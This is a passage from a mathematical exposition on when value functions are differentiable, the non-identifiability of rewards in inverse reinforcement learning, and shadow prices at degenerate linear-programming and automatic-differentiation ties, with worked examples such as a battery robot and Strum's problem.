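The proof uses a "sandwich" argument. Suppose L and U are smooth functions with L ≤ F ≤ U near a point, and all three are equal at that point. The gap between U and L is smallest there, so U and L have the same slope. F lies between them, so it must have that slope too, even if it isn't continuous anywhere else.

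For the lower function, suppose the worker has made the best plan for one level of wealth in T − 1. If she arrives with slightly more or less, she keeps her planned work decision and savings and changes only her consumption. Her value from doing this is never above the optimal value V, and it equals V at the planned wealth. It is smooth in wealth because wealth affects it only through the logarithm of her consumption.

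The upper function comes from the fact that her choice in T − 2 is the best one. Call the maximum of her objective φ*. No level of consumption gives more than φ*, so

0.98 V(M − c + 20) ≤ φ* − log(c) + 1

with equality at her optimal c. The right-hand side is smooth in c. So V has a smooth function touching it from above and another touching it from below at the wealth she takes into T − 1, and is differentiable there. A point where the slope jumps up can't have a smooth function touching it from above, which is why she never chooses to go to one.

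Clausen and Strub call this kind of inference "reverse calculus" because it goes from the smoothness of a whole to the smoothness of its parts. It also works under uncertainty, as in their example of a worker who saves without knowing whether returns will be good or bad. The value function is differentiable at her chosen savings in both cases. Upward jumps in slope add up when we average over outcomes, so a kink in one case can't cancel a kink in the other.

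The result applies only to the wealth that the worker chooses to carry forward, not to the wealth she starts with. If she starts T − 2 with exactly 30.56, the value function still has two slopes at that point, so there is no single marginal value.

The agent's choice also has to be in the interior of the available range. If the battery robot can hold only two units of charge, starts with less than that, and can buy more at 0.5 per unit, it fills the battery because extra charge is always worth at least 1 per unit. It stops at m = 2, on the indifference boundary, but would have gone past the kink with a bigger battery.

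The remaining condition is that every function in the objective has a smooth function touching it from below at the chosen point. This rules out points where a slope suddenly drops, which are often the optimal choices. For example, if a worker's tax rate rises at some level of income, earning exactly that much is often best. Clausen and Strub's main application has a similar exception. Lenders charge a borrower the risk-free rate up to some level of debt, and more beyond it, because he might default. The interest rate has a kink at that level, and he may choose to borrow exactly that much. At any other optimal level of debt, both the interest rate and the value of continuing are differentiable.

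The theorem doesn't require concave values or bounded slopes, which matters here because the slope of log(c) has no upper limit as consumption goes to zero. It also doesn't require one-sided slopes to exist. With an infinite horizon there can be infinitely many kinks, and Clausen and Strub draw a function whose kinks accumulate at a point where the slope keeps oscillating and there is no right-hand derivative.

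### Why a nearly optimal policy has no such guarantee

The smooth function above V exists only because the worker's choice is exactly optimal. If she could do even slightly better nearby, her objective would rise above φ* as calculated from her actual choice, and the sandwich argument would lose its upper bound.

A small mistake can put the worker exactly on the kink. If she has 30.56 in T − 2 and consumes 20.12, she lands there, and her utility is 0.021 lower than under the best choice, about the same as losing 2 percent of one period's consumption. The marginal value of wealth jumps by two thirds at the kink, and it would do so however small her loss was.

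The value that a nearly optimal policy earns can be even less well behaved as a function of wealth than the best attainable value. The envelope theorem leaves out any effect of wealth through the choice. Hosoya (2025), in *Clarke Differentials and the Envelope Theorem in Dynamic Programming*, writes this effect as the effect of the choice on the payoff times the slope of the choice. The first factor is zero at an exact interior optimum. Under a nearly optimal policy, it may be small but nonzero, while the slope of the choice can be enormous near a jump, so their product can be large.

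Suppose a smooth function approximator, such as a neural network, has learned the worker's consumption rule in T − 2 but can't reproduce the jump, so consumption falls in a straight line from 24.0 to 17.2 as wealth rises from 30.51 to 30.61. If she behaves optimally from T − 1 on, this policy loses at most about 0.021 in value. But the policy's value falls at an average rate of about 0.33 per unit of wealth over a little more than the first half of that range, then rises at about 0.55 over the rest. The correct marginal value is 0.042 below the tie and 0.058 above it. Differentiating the policy's value would therefore give a marginal value that is, on average, negative over the first part of the range and about ten times the correct one over the rest.

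If the retirement threshold is slightly wrong, the value the worker earns has a jump instead of a kink. If she retires in T − 1 as soon as her wealth reaches 30, instead of 30.44, the value she earns drops by 0.011 at 30. Under any continuous consumption rule in T − 2 that takes her wealth across 30, the value earned from T − 2 has the same drop, reduced only by discounting. Jumps in earned value therefore spread backwards in much the same way as kinks in the best value.

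The value function of a policy that is far from optimal may have no usable slope anywhere. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) gives an example in which the state x is a number between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and a fixed policy moves the state to 4x(1 − x). If the discount factor is at least 1/2, the value of this policy is continuous in x but has no derivative at any point. The distance between two nearby states can grow by a factor of up to four at each step, and discounting doesn't shrink later rewards fast enough to offset this growth. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value differentiable.

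*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) finds the same problem more generally for deterministic policies in systems where nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks their effects. The problem doesn't require a tie between actions. The earlier result that kinks have measure zero doesn't apply here, because it holds only for Lipschitz functions and these values are not Lipschitz.

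## What do a policy's actions alone reveal about its trade-offs?

In the examples so far, we knew the rewards and differentiated the value they produced. Someone watching a competitor's trading program or a mouse in a maze sees only actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain those actions. The observer usually assumes that the behaviour is optimal, and often that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time taken or energy used, so only the weights are unknown. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, the amount of one feature that the agent would give up for one more unit of the other.

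### Each choice is an inequality

Suppose an agent's reward is w₁ times feature 1 plus w₂ times feature 2, with both weights positive. Its choices depend only on the ratio p = w₂/w₁, so we can count reward in units of feature 1. The agent can take an option with features (4, 1), worth 4 + p, or one with features (2, 2), worth 2 + 2p. It takes (4, 1). If that choice is optimal,

4 + p ≥ 2 + 2p, so p ≤ 2

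In another state, the agent takes (2, 2) over (3, 1). This means 2 + 2p ≥ 3 + p, so p ≥ 1. The two choices together put p in the interval [1, 2], and they fit 1.1 or 1.9 just as well as 1.5.

If the agent had taken (3, 1) in the second state, the inequality would be p ≤ 1. The interval would then be [0, 1], if we count zero as a possible weight, and the first choice would add nothing to it. There are four possible policies:

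| First choice | Second choice | Total features | Values of p that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 2) | 0 to 1 |
| (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (6, 3) | 1 to 2 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | 2 or more |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (5, 3) | none |

No positive weights fit the last policy, because (6, 3) has more of feature 1 and as much of feature 2. An observer would have to conclude that the agent makes mistakes or cares about something else. A common response is to let each inequality fail by some amount and penalise the failures. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates inverse reinforcement learning as a convex optimisation problem of this kind.

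When actions have later consequences, we compare expected discounted features instead of immediate ones. Write μ(x, a) for the expected discounted total of each feature after the agent takes action a in state x and then follows its policy. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a result of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell: if the agent takes a in state x, then for every alternative b,

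w · [μ(x, a) − μ(x, b)] ≥ 0

Each inequality restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone, so if w is in the set, every positive multiple of w is too. To find the interval for an exchange rate between two positive weights, we fix one at 1 and solve two linear programmes for the smallest and largest values the other can take within the cone. The interval can be unbounded.

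Brown and Niekum's own example has an unbounded interval. Their agent moves on a grid of two rows and three columns, with a discount factor of 0.9. The top-left cell ends the episode, the cell next to it is grey and the others are white. From the top-right corner, the agent walks round the grey cell. After the common terms cancel, the detour adds 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 white cells for each grey cell avoided. So if white cells have a negative weight, a grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one, with no upper limit. A path that starts elsewhere on the grid shows only that a grey cell is no better than a white one.

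### The best value as a function of the weights

If a process has finitely many states and actions, it has finitely many deterministic policies. With fixed transition probabilities, each policy π has a fixed vector of expected discounted features μ(π), so its value is linear in the weights. The best value is the largest of these:

V(w) = max over π of w · μ(π)

V is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the weights, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Its slope is the vector of expected discounted features of an optimal policy. Inside each cone of weights, the same policy stays optimal, so the slope is constant. On the boundary between two cones, policies with different features tie, and V has a kink.

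In the two-choice example, the best total is 7 + 2p for p up to 1, then 6 + 3p for p up to 2, and 4 + 4p after that. The slope is the amount of feature 2 that the agent collects, which rises from 2 to 3 to 4. Because V is convex, raising the weight on a feature never makes an optimal agent collect less of it.

This slope is easy to confuse with the exchange rate, which is p. An observer who sees the agent collect (6, 3) knows that the slope of V with respect to p is 3, since the agent collected three units of feature 2. But the observer can't determine p, because V has the same slope everywhere between p = 1 and p = 2. At the kink, where p is exactly 1, the agent may collect 2 or 3 units of feature 2, so the generalised gradient is [2, 3] and one set of weights has many slopes. An observer of a deterministic policy usually faces the problem that many sets of weights give the same slope.

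*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same set geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it visits each state-action pair, and together these points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. The rewards that make a given corner best form its normal cone. A sharp corner is farthest in many directions, so observing its policy narrows down the reward only slightly.

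### Fitting a reward by gradient descent

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2007), Neu and Szepesvári found rewards by gradient descent, although the optimal values have kinks. Their method adjusts a reward's parameters θ until the nearly greedy policy for that reward matches an expert's actions. It measures the mismatch by the squared differences in action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. Reducing this mismatch requires computing how the optimal action values change with θ.

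They first show that the action values can't change too fast. Suppose no reward changes by more than R per unit change in θ, and calculate the action values by value iteration, starting from zero. If the current action values change by at most L per unit, the next ones change by at most R + γL, because a maximum changes no faster than the fastest of its options. Repeating this from L = 0 gives

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

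The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same as in Xu's bound. The optimal action values are therefore Lipschitz in θ, and by Rademacher's theorem they are differentiable except on a set of measure zero.

Where the derivative exists, it solves the fixed-point equation

φ(x, a) = ∂r(x, a)/∂θ + γ E[φ(y, b)]

where y is the next state and b is the action that a greedy policy takes there. This is the usual equation for a policy's action values, with the reward's derivative in place of the reward. So a program that can evaluate a policy can also differentiate the optimal values. It finds a greedy policy, holds it fixed, and evaluates it once for each parameter, using that derivative as the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative with respect to a weight is just the feature, and φ is the same as μ.

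Suppose the agent above makes its two choices one after the other, with γ = 0.9 and p between 1 and 2. The best policy takes (4, 1) and then (2, 2), which gives φ = (4, 1) + 0.9 × (2, 2) = (5.8, 2.8) and a value of 5.8 + 2.8p. At p = 1, the second choice is a tie between (2, 2) and (3, 1). A greedy policy that takes (3, 1) there gives φ = (6.7, 1.9). Both policies are worth 8.6 at p = 1, but their values have slopes of 2.8 and 1.9 in p. The generalised gradient with respect to p at that point is [1.9, 2.8], and the tie-breaking rule determines which member the program returns.

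Neu and Szepesvári handle ties with Fréchet subdifferentials. A Fréchet subgradient is a slope that, to first order, never overstates the function's value after a small change. For a convex function, such as the optimal value here, the set of Fréchet subgradients is Clarke's generalised gradient. Neu and Szepesvári's proof follows a subgradient through each step of value iteration, using the rule that a subgradient of any option that attains a maximum is also a subgradient of the maximum. The envelope argument, which holds a greedy policy fixed while θ changes, gives the same result.

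The greedy policy still jumps as θ changes, even though the action values don't, so Neu and Szepesvári replace it with a smooth, nearly greedy one (a later section covers smoothing). They also use natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. This helps because many parameter settings give nearly the same policy.

Tan, Terekhov and Delong (2020), in *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, had the same difficulty inferring costs and constraints from decisions. If two decisions tie, the difference between the predicted and observed decisions depends on which one the solver returns. The difference between their objective values doesn't depend on the solver's choice, but a model in which every cost is zero fits perfectly by that measure, so Tan and colleagues need prior knowledge to rule that model out.

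Neu and Szepesvári tested their method on 10 by 10 grids, where each move succeeded 70 percent of the time and the reward was a weighted sum of five features. The data were usually ten optimal paths of 100 steps. They compared three versions of their method with Abbeel and Ng's (2004) "max margin" algorithm, which searches for a policy with the same expected features as the expert. RPROP is a rule for adapting the step size. The table gives mean errors, with standard deviations in brackets.

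| Method | Original features | Linearly transformed features | Features perturbed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

Plain gradients had the lowest mean error with the original features, and natural gradients did best when the features were transformed or noisy. Many standard deviations are as large as the means, so some of the differences are uncertain. The errors measure how much the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's, not whether the learned weights were right.

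Their second test is a sailing problem whose true reward has a weight of −100,000 on sailing into the wind, while the other weights are between −1 and −4. If the best route never goes into the wind, doubling that penalty doesn't change the sailor's actions. A learner could therefore copy the sailor perfectly and still be wrong about the weight by a factor of two.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation. It treats the expert's choices as random, with better actions more likely.

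### Why many rewards fit the same policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and called its large size "degeneracy". The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal. It also includes every positive multiple of any reward in the set.

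Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat some of this ambiguity as a matter of units. They write the reward as a function of the state and prove that multiplying it by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, does not change behaviour in any environment. For example, state rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless here because exchange rates between weights don't depend on the overall scale.

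A more serious ambiguity affects the value of a state variable such as charge. Suppose we add 5m to the pay for both of the battery robot's jobs. The short job is now worth 4 + 6m and the long job 8m. They still tie at m = 2, and the robot makes the same choice as before at every level of charge. But the marginal value of charge is now 6 below the tie and 8 above it, instead of 1 and 3. We couldn't tell these cases apart even with a complete record of the robot's choices.

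The same thing happens over many steps. We can add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state (if Φ is bounded, or zero when the episode ends). This remainder is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change, but we can shift the value of each state by any amount.

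Recent work has established how large this ambiguity is for softmax agents, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the exponential of each action's value. Such an agent reveals more than a greedy one, because its probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. Even so, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that behaviour identifies the reward only up to a function of the state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula showing that, for a given random policy and any value function, exactly one reward produces both. The policy therefore does not restrict the value function or its slopes. The reward identification in the paper's title assumes that the reward is sparse or has low rank, which is information from outside the behaviour.

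More data from the same setting doesn't identify the true reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave their program the exact optimal policy and transition probabilities for a numerical example. The program found a reward that closely reproduced the policy but differed from the true reward.

Assuming the features are known, as in the exchange-rate example, removes most of this freedom. If the jobs' pay can contain only the terms 4 + m and 3m, the observer has ruled out the extra 5m in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) instead uses a normalisation to select one reward from all those that fit. But a marginal value calculated from that reward depends partly on the normalisation.

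The same is true of methods that return one set of weights from a cone. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from others as much as possible. In the exchange-rate example, the agent's two choices beat the alternatives by 2w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁. If the weights sum to 1, maximising the sum of these margins gives p = 1, which makes the agent indifferent in the second choice, while maximising the smaller margin gives p = 1.5.

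*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) suggests maximising the agent's advantage over a poor policy, such as one that chooses at random, which also gives p = 1 here. Someone who saw only the output might report an exchange rate of 1 or 1.5 as a finding, when the evidence supports any rate from 1 to 2.

### What narrows the range

Observing more states narrows the current interval if the options in those states tie at a value of p inside it. Suppose the agent also takes (5, 1) over (2, 3). Then 5 + p ≥ 2 + 3p, so p ≤ 1.5, and the interval shrinks from [1, 2] to [1, 1.5]. Taking (5, 1) over (1, 2) would show only that p ≤ 4, which the observer already knew.

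For the battery robot, the useful states are close to the indifference boundary. Suppose an observer knows that the short job is worth 4 + m and the long job is worth 3wm, but doesn't know w. Seeing the short job at m = 1 and the long job at m = 3 puts w between 0.78 and 1.67. The marginal value of charge at m = 3 is 3w, so it could be anything from 2.33 to 5. If the robot also does the short job at m = 1.9 and the long job at m = 2.1, the range shrinks to between 2.90 and 3.11. (A later section covers searching for the switching point by experiment.)

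Brown and Niekum measured how much the choice of states matters. On random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, their algorithm selected about 17 state–action pairs whose inequalities together define the cone. A learner given these pairs chose wrong actions in 0.7 percent of states, compared with 10 percent for a learner given about 18 pairs drawn at random from the same optimal policy.

A tie would be the most informative observation. If the agent sometimes takes (4, 1) and sometimes (2, 2) in the same state, and both are optimal, then p is exactly 2. A deterministic policy never reveals a tie, because its tie-breaking rule always selects the same action. With more than two features, one tie doesn't determine all the exchange rates. Brown and Niekum found that an earlier algorithm, which measured uncertainty by the volume of the cone, stopped as soon as it encountered a tie. The tie confined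 the weights to a flat slice with zero volume, but that slice could still contain very different exchange rates.

Changing an agent's environment can reveal trade-offs that its behavior in the original environment cannot. In an example by Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If it stays where it arrives and has a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of the reward at x.

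Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only about log(d/ε) experiments to recover the rewards of d states, apart from their units, to within ε. The experimenter finds the best and worst states, then offers the agent a choice between each other state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds each time. They admit that this experimenter is very powerful, and they also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. When they used only one maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried misestimated at least one square's reward by more than 5.

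Cao and colleagues show that observing a softmax agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also remove the ambiguity. If γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) is added to the reward at each step, the additions cancel over time only when the agent's discount factor is that same γ.

Watching the battery robot trade charge for something else would help reveal its trade-offs. At m = 1, the original robot would accept 0.6 of reward for half a unit of charge. If its jobs gave an extra 5m of reward, that charge would be worth 3, and it would refuse. This one offer would distinguish the two robots, even though they always do the same jobs.

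If the observer knows only that mistakes are possible, the range of possible values for p widens. Suppose each choice in the original example may be worse than the alternative by up to 0.5 units of feature 1. The interval for p then grows from [1, 2] to [0.5, 2.5].

A mistake of known size can be more informative than a correct choice. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of possible rewards for an expert whose loss lies in a known range. If the agent takes (3, 1) when (2, 2) was better, and the observer knows that it lost between 0.2 and 0.5 by doing so, then p − 1 must be between 0.2 and 0.5, which puts p in [1.2, 1.5]. A correct choice between the same options would have shown only that p is at least 1.

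Kim and colleagues combine evidence from several imperfect demonstrators, assuming an upper limit on each one's loss. Each demonstrator adds an inequality, so the set of possible rewards never grows. It must shrink if a new demonstrator does things that no earlier one did and its assumed loss is small enough. They tested this on grids with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how much the truly best policy loses when judged by the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

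This measure can't show how well a method recovers exchange rates, because a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. Their method avoids constant rewards by maximising the demonstrators' advantage over a poor policy. Their language-model test is stricter in this respect. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and the learned model had to rank a correct answer above a nearly correct one. It succeeded 75 percent of the time with all five demonstrators, against 50 percent for a constant reward and an average of 32 percent for the maximum-entropy method.

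When the limits on the demonstrators' losses are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. The width of the interval for an exchange rate then depends on the analyst's tuning as well as the agent's behaviour.

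## Which shadow price is reported when several are valid?

A resource may have several valid prices even when we know the agent's rewards exactly. Suppose an agent can idle, for a reward of 0 at a cost of 0, or work, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, and has a budget b on its expected cost. If it can randomise, it works with probability b when b is below 1 and always works when b is 1 or more. Its best expected reward is therefore 10 · min(b, 1).

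To find the multiplier on the budget, we remove the budget and charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost, but give it a credit of λb. The most it can then get is

g(λ) = λb + max(0, 10 − λ)

For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on what the agent can earn within its budget, because the charge to a policy that stays within the budget is no more than its credit. A multiplier is a λ that minimizes this bound. When b = 0.6, the multiplier is 10 and the bound is 6, which the agent earns by working 60 percent of the time. When b is above 1, the multiplier is 0. When b = 1, g(λ) has its minimum value of 10 at every λ from 0 to 10, so all of these are valid multipliers.

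At b = 1, adding budget doesn't change the budgeted agent's value, while removing budget lowers it by 10 per unit. This value is concave in b, so its slope can only drop at a kink, whereas the slope of the battery robot's value jumps up at m = 2.

The probability of working cannot exceed the budget b or 1, and these two limits coincide at b = 1. There, the optimality conditions require only that the multipliers on the two limits add up to 10, so a solver can assign all 10 to the budget, all 10 to the other limit, or divide it between them.

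### A price for a mixture the policy cannot play

A greedy policy chooses one action without randomising, so the agent earns 0 when b is below 1 and 10 when b is 1 or more. This step function has zero slope on both sides of b = 1, where it jumps by 10.

The multiplier is the same whether or not the agent can randomise, because g(λ) doesn't change. With b = 0.6 the multiplier is still 10 and the lowest bound is still 6, but the deterministic agent earns 0. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best value the agent can achieve, is therefore 6. Raising b from 0.6 to 0.7 would add 1 to the randomising agent's reward and nothing to the deterministic agent's. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 would add 10 to the deterministic agent's reward, although the multiplier implies a gain of only 4.

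A constrained Markov decision process extends this problem to many states and steps. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward while keeping one or more expected discounted costs within budgets. If the agent can randomise, this is a linear programme whose variables are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. A linear programme with a finite optimum has no duality gap, so the multiplier on a budget is the slope of the best value with respect to that budget, wherever that slope exists.

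As the last section described, these frequencies form a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. A budget constraint cuts the solid and creates new corners along its edges, and the best policy is often at one of these. If the agent visits n states, the programme has n consistency equations and one budget constraint, so a corner has at most n + 1 positive frequencies. Each visited state needs at least one, so the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state. If the agent doesn't randomise there, it may earn much less.

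The size of the gap also depends on what the policy can observe. Suppose an agent chooses between idling and working at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9, and always working has a discounted cost of 10 and a discounted reward of 100. If there is only one state, a deterministic policy that sees only the state must always work or always idle, so with a budget of 6 it must idle and earns nothing. A deterministic policy that also sees a clock can work for eight steps, idle for four, work on the thirteenth, and continue choosing steps so that its discounted cost is exactly 6. It then earns 60, as much as a randomising agent. In this example, a clock closes the gap for every budget whenever γ is at least 1/2, because later steps can always use up the budget left over from a skipped step.

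Training methods often find the multiplier by raising λ when the agent exceeds its budget and lowering it when the agent is under budget. With b = 0.6 in the one-step problem, a greedy agent works when λ is below 10 and idles when λ is above 10. If each update changes λ in proportion to the excess or shortfall, λ oscillates around 10 and the agent works in about 60 percent of the rounds, which is the right mixture when averaged over training. But if an engineer stops training and keeps only the latest policy, the agent either always works, and exceeds its budget, or always idles.

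The battery robot can have a duality gap too. Suppose it can use up to 4 units of charge in an episode, and we limit its average use to m. It earns 4 in an episode where it uses nothing and 12 in one where it uses 4 units, so by mixing the two it can average 4 + 2m. The multiplier is then 2 for every m between 0 and 4. The shadow prices in the first section, 1 at m = 1 and 3 at m = 3, apply to a robot that has m units in every episode and can't save charge for later. For that robot, a multiplier of 2 is wrong at both levels. At m = 2 it would look plausible because it lies in the generalised gradient, but it is the value of charge to a robot that mixes episodes and earns 8 on average, while the robot with 2 units in every episode earns 6.

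### Degenerate linear programmes

Randomising closes the duality gap but doesn't remove the ties. Gal (1986), in *Shadow Prices and Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming under Degeneracy*, surveys a debate among operations researchers about what the multipliers mean in such cases. He gives an example from Strum, who was probably the first to publish on the question:

maximise 2x₁ + 3x₂, subject to

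3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 48
3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 120
x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 56

with x₁ and x₂ at least zero. We can think of x₁ and x₂ as amounts of two products and of the constraints as limits on three resources. The best plan is to make 8 of the first product and 24 of the second, for a profit of 88. This uses up all three resources, although any two of the constraints would be enough to fix the plan. A solution with such a surplus of binding constraints is degenerate.

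With one more unit of the third resource, the best plan is 6 and 25.5, and the profit is 88.5. With one unit less, the best plan is 8.2 and 23.4, and the profit is 86.6. So gaining a unit raises profit by 0.5, while losing one lowers it by 1.4.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme whose variables are the multipliers, one for each constraint of the first. Strum's dual has two optimal corner solutions, which we can call price list A and price list B. Every weighted average of the two is also optimal.

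| Resource | Price list A | Price list B | Worth of one more unit | Cost of one less unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Neither list gives the value of an added unit for all three resources, or the cost of a lost unit for all three. A manager using list A would pay up to 0.5 for another unit of the second resource, even though it would add nothing to profit. A manager using list B would give away a unit of that resource, reducing profit by 0.5.

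Aucamp and Steinberg (1979), in *On the Nonquivalence of Shadow Prices and Dual Variables*, showed that the optimal dual values of a degenerate solution are not necessarily shadow prices. According to Gal, they later proved that the worth of a gain is the lowest price that any optimal dual solution puts on the resource, and Akgül added that the cost of a loss is the highest. (Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, credits both results to a 1980 paper by Gauvin.)

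This is Danskin's theorem with a minimum instead of a maximum. The best profit equals the lowest total valuation of the resources, 48y₁ + 120y₂ + 56y₃, over all price lists y that satisfy the dual's constraints. When a limit rises, the valuation that rises most slowly becomes the lowest.

Eilon and Flavell argued that a resource could have more than two prices. For Strum's example they gave a third list, with prices of −1/9 for the first resource, 7/9 for the second and 0 for the third. Flavell repeated in a later letter that there can be more than two sets of prices, and that some prices can be negative. Gal rejects this, and Strum's example supports him. The third list satisfies the equations for the best plan, but a negative price would mean that spare capacity reduces profit, when the firm could leave it unused. Other problems can have more than two optimal price lists, but each resource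 still has only one price for a small gain and one for a small loss.

Akgül also considered package deals, in which several resources change together. In Strum's example, one more unit of the second resource is worth nothing on its own and one more unit of the third is worth 0.5, but together they raise the firm's profit by 1. We find this figure by adding the two prices within each list, which gives 1 for list A and 1.4 for list B, and taking the lower total. Adding the lowest price for each resource gives 0.5, which is too low because no optimal list contains both of those prices. The pair (1, 6) in the battery robot's example was wrong for the same reason.

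Deleting a redundant constraint can remove the degeneracy, but the firm may not be able to earn the resulting price. The second constraint in Strum's example is redundant because any plan that satisfies the other two also satisfies it. Without it, list B is the only optimal list, so the third resource has a single price of 1.4. But if the firm gets another unit of that resource, the plan that would earn the extra 1.4 needs 121.8 units of the second resource, and the firm has only 120. Aucamp and Steinberg pointed out that a redundant constraint can affect the shadow prices of the others. Deleting redundant constraints also doesn't always remove degeneracy, since Gal gives another example that is degenerate but has no redundant constraints.

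### Why two correct solvers can disagree

A solver based on the simplex method moves from corner to corner and stops at the first one that passes its test for optimality. The dual corner it reports can depend on its starting point, its pivoting rules and the order of the constraints. An interior-point solver approaches the optimum from inside the feasible region. Unless it moves to a corner at the end, it tends to return a point in the middle of the set of optimal duals. In Strum's example, this would put the price of the third resource at about 1.04, which is wrong for both an increase and a decrease in that resource.

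Ho gives a published case in which two programs list different prices. The problem is to minimise

74A + 40B + 50C + 10D

while meeting three requirements:

3A + B + 2C ≥ 8
2A + 2B + D ≥ 11
4A + 3C ≥ 10.667

The cheapest plan uses 2.667 of A and 5.667 of D, and costs 254. LINDO, a commercial package, listed prices of 0, 10 and 13.5 for the three requirements (ignoring the minus signs it uses for costs). Ho's experimental code listed 18, 10 and 0. Both lists are optimal dual solutions.

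Ho then changed each requirement by 0.1 and solved the problem again. Raising the first requirement increased the cost by 1.8, and raising the third increased it by 1.35. Lowering either one saved nothing, because 2.667 units of A exactly meet both requirements, and the unchanged requirement still calls for that amount. A planner who relied on LINDO's list would have concluded that raising the first requirement costs nothing, when each extra unit costs 18.

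LINDO's output did contain a warning. Next to each requirement it printed the allowable increase and decrease, which are how far that requirement could rise or fall before the current basis stopped applying. For the first and third requirements both figures were zero. Ho proves that if the allowable increase is above zero, the listed price is correct for an increase, and likewise for a decrease. The second requirement passes this test in both directions, so its price of 10 is reliable. When a figure is zero, the price may still be correct, but the user needs to check it. For example, LINDO's price of 0 for the first requirement is correct for a decrease.

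Ho did this work in 1987 and acknowledges that the software is outdated, but says the principles still hold. Later papers make similar complaints. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Jansen, de Jong and colleagues, 1997) describes problems with the output of standard software and proposes a framework for a complete analysis. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) attributes much of the confusion to packages that report when a basis stays optimal, while managers want to know when a decision stays optimal. Koltai and Tatay (2011) found that most linear programming software still gave misleading sensitivity information at degenerate solutions.

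### What automatic differentiation returns at a tie

Machine-learning libraries calculate slopes by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. At a tied maximum, the slope that the chain rule requires doesn't exist, so the library has to use a convention. One convention passes the whole slope to a single tied entry, which for the battery robot at m = 2 gives 1 or 3, depending on which job the program selects. Another splits the slope evenly between the tied entries, which gives 2.

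The answer can also depend on how the programmer writes the function. Write relu(u) for the larger of u and 0, and suppose that the library takes its slope at u = 0 to be 0, as is common. The robot's best attainable value is the same function in each of these forms:

(4 + m) + relu(2m − 4)
3m + relu(4 − 2m)

At m = 2, automatic differentiation gives a slope of 1 for the first form and 3 for the second. Both are at least members of the generalised gradient, [1, 3]. But we can also add the expression

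relu(2m − 4) − relu(4 − 2m) − (2m − 4)

which is zero for every m. At m = 2 the library gives it a slope of −2. Adding it to the first form leaves the robot's value unchanged everywhere but changes the calculated marginal value from 1 to −1, as if charge were harmful.

Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*, use a similar function:

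tanh(z) + relu(−z) + z − relu(z)

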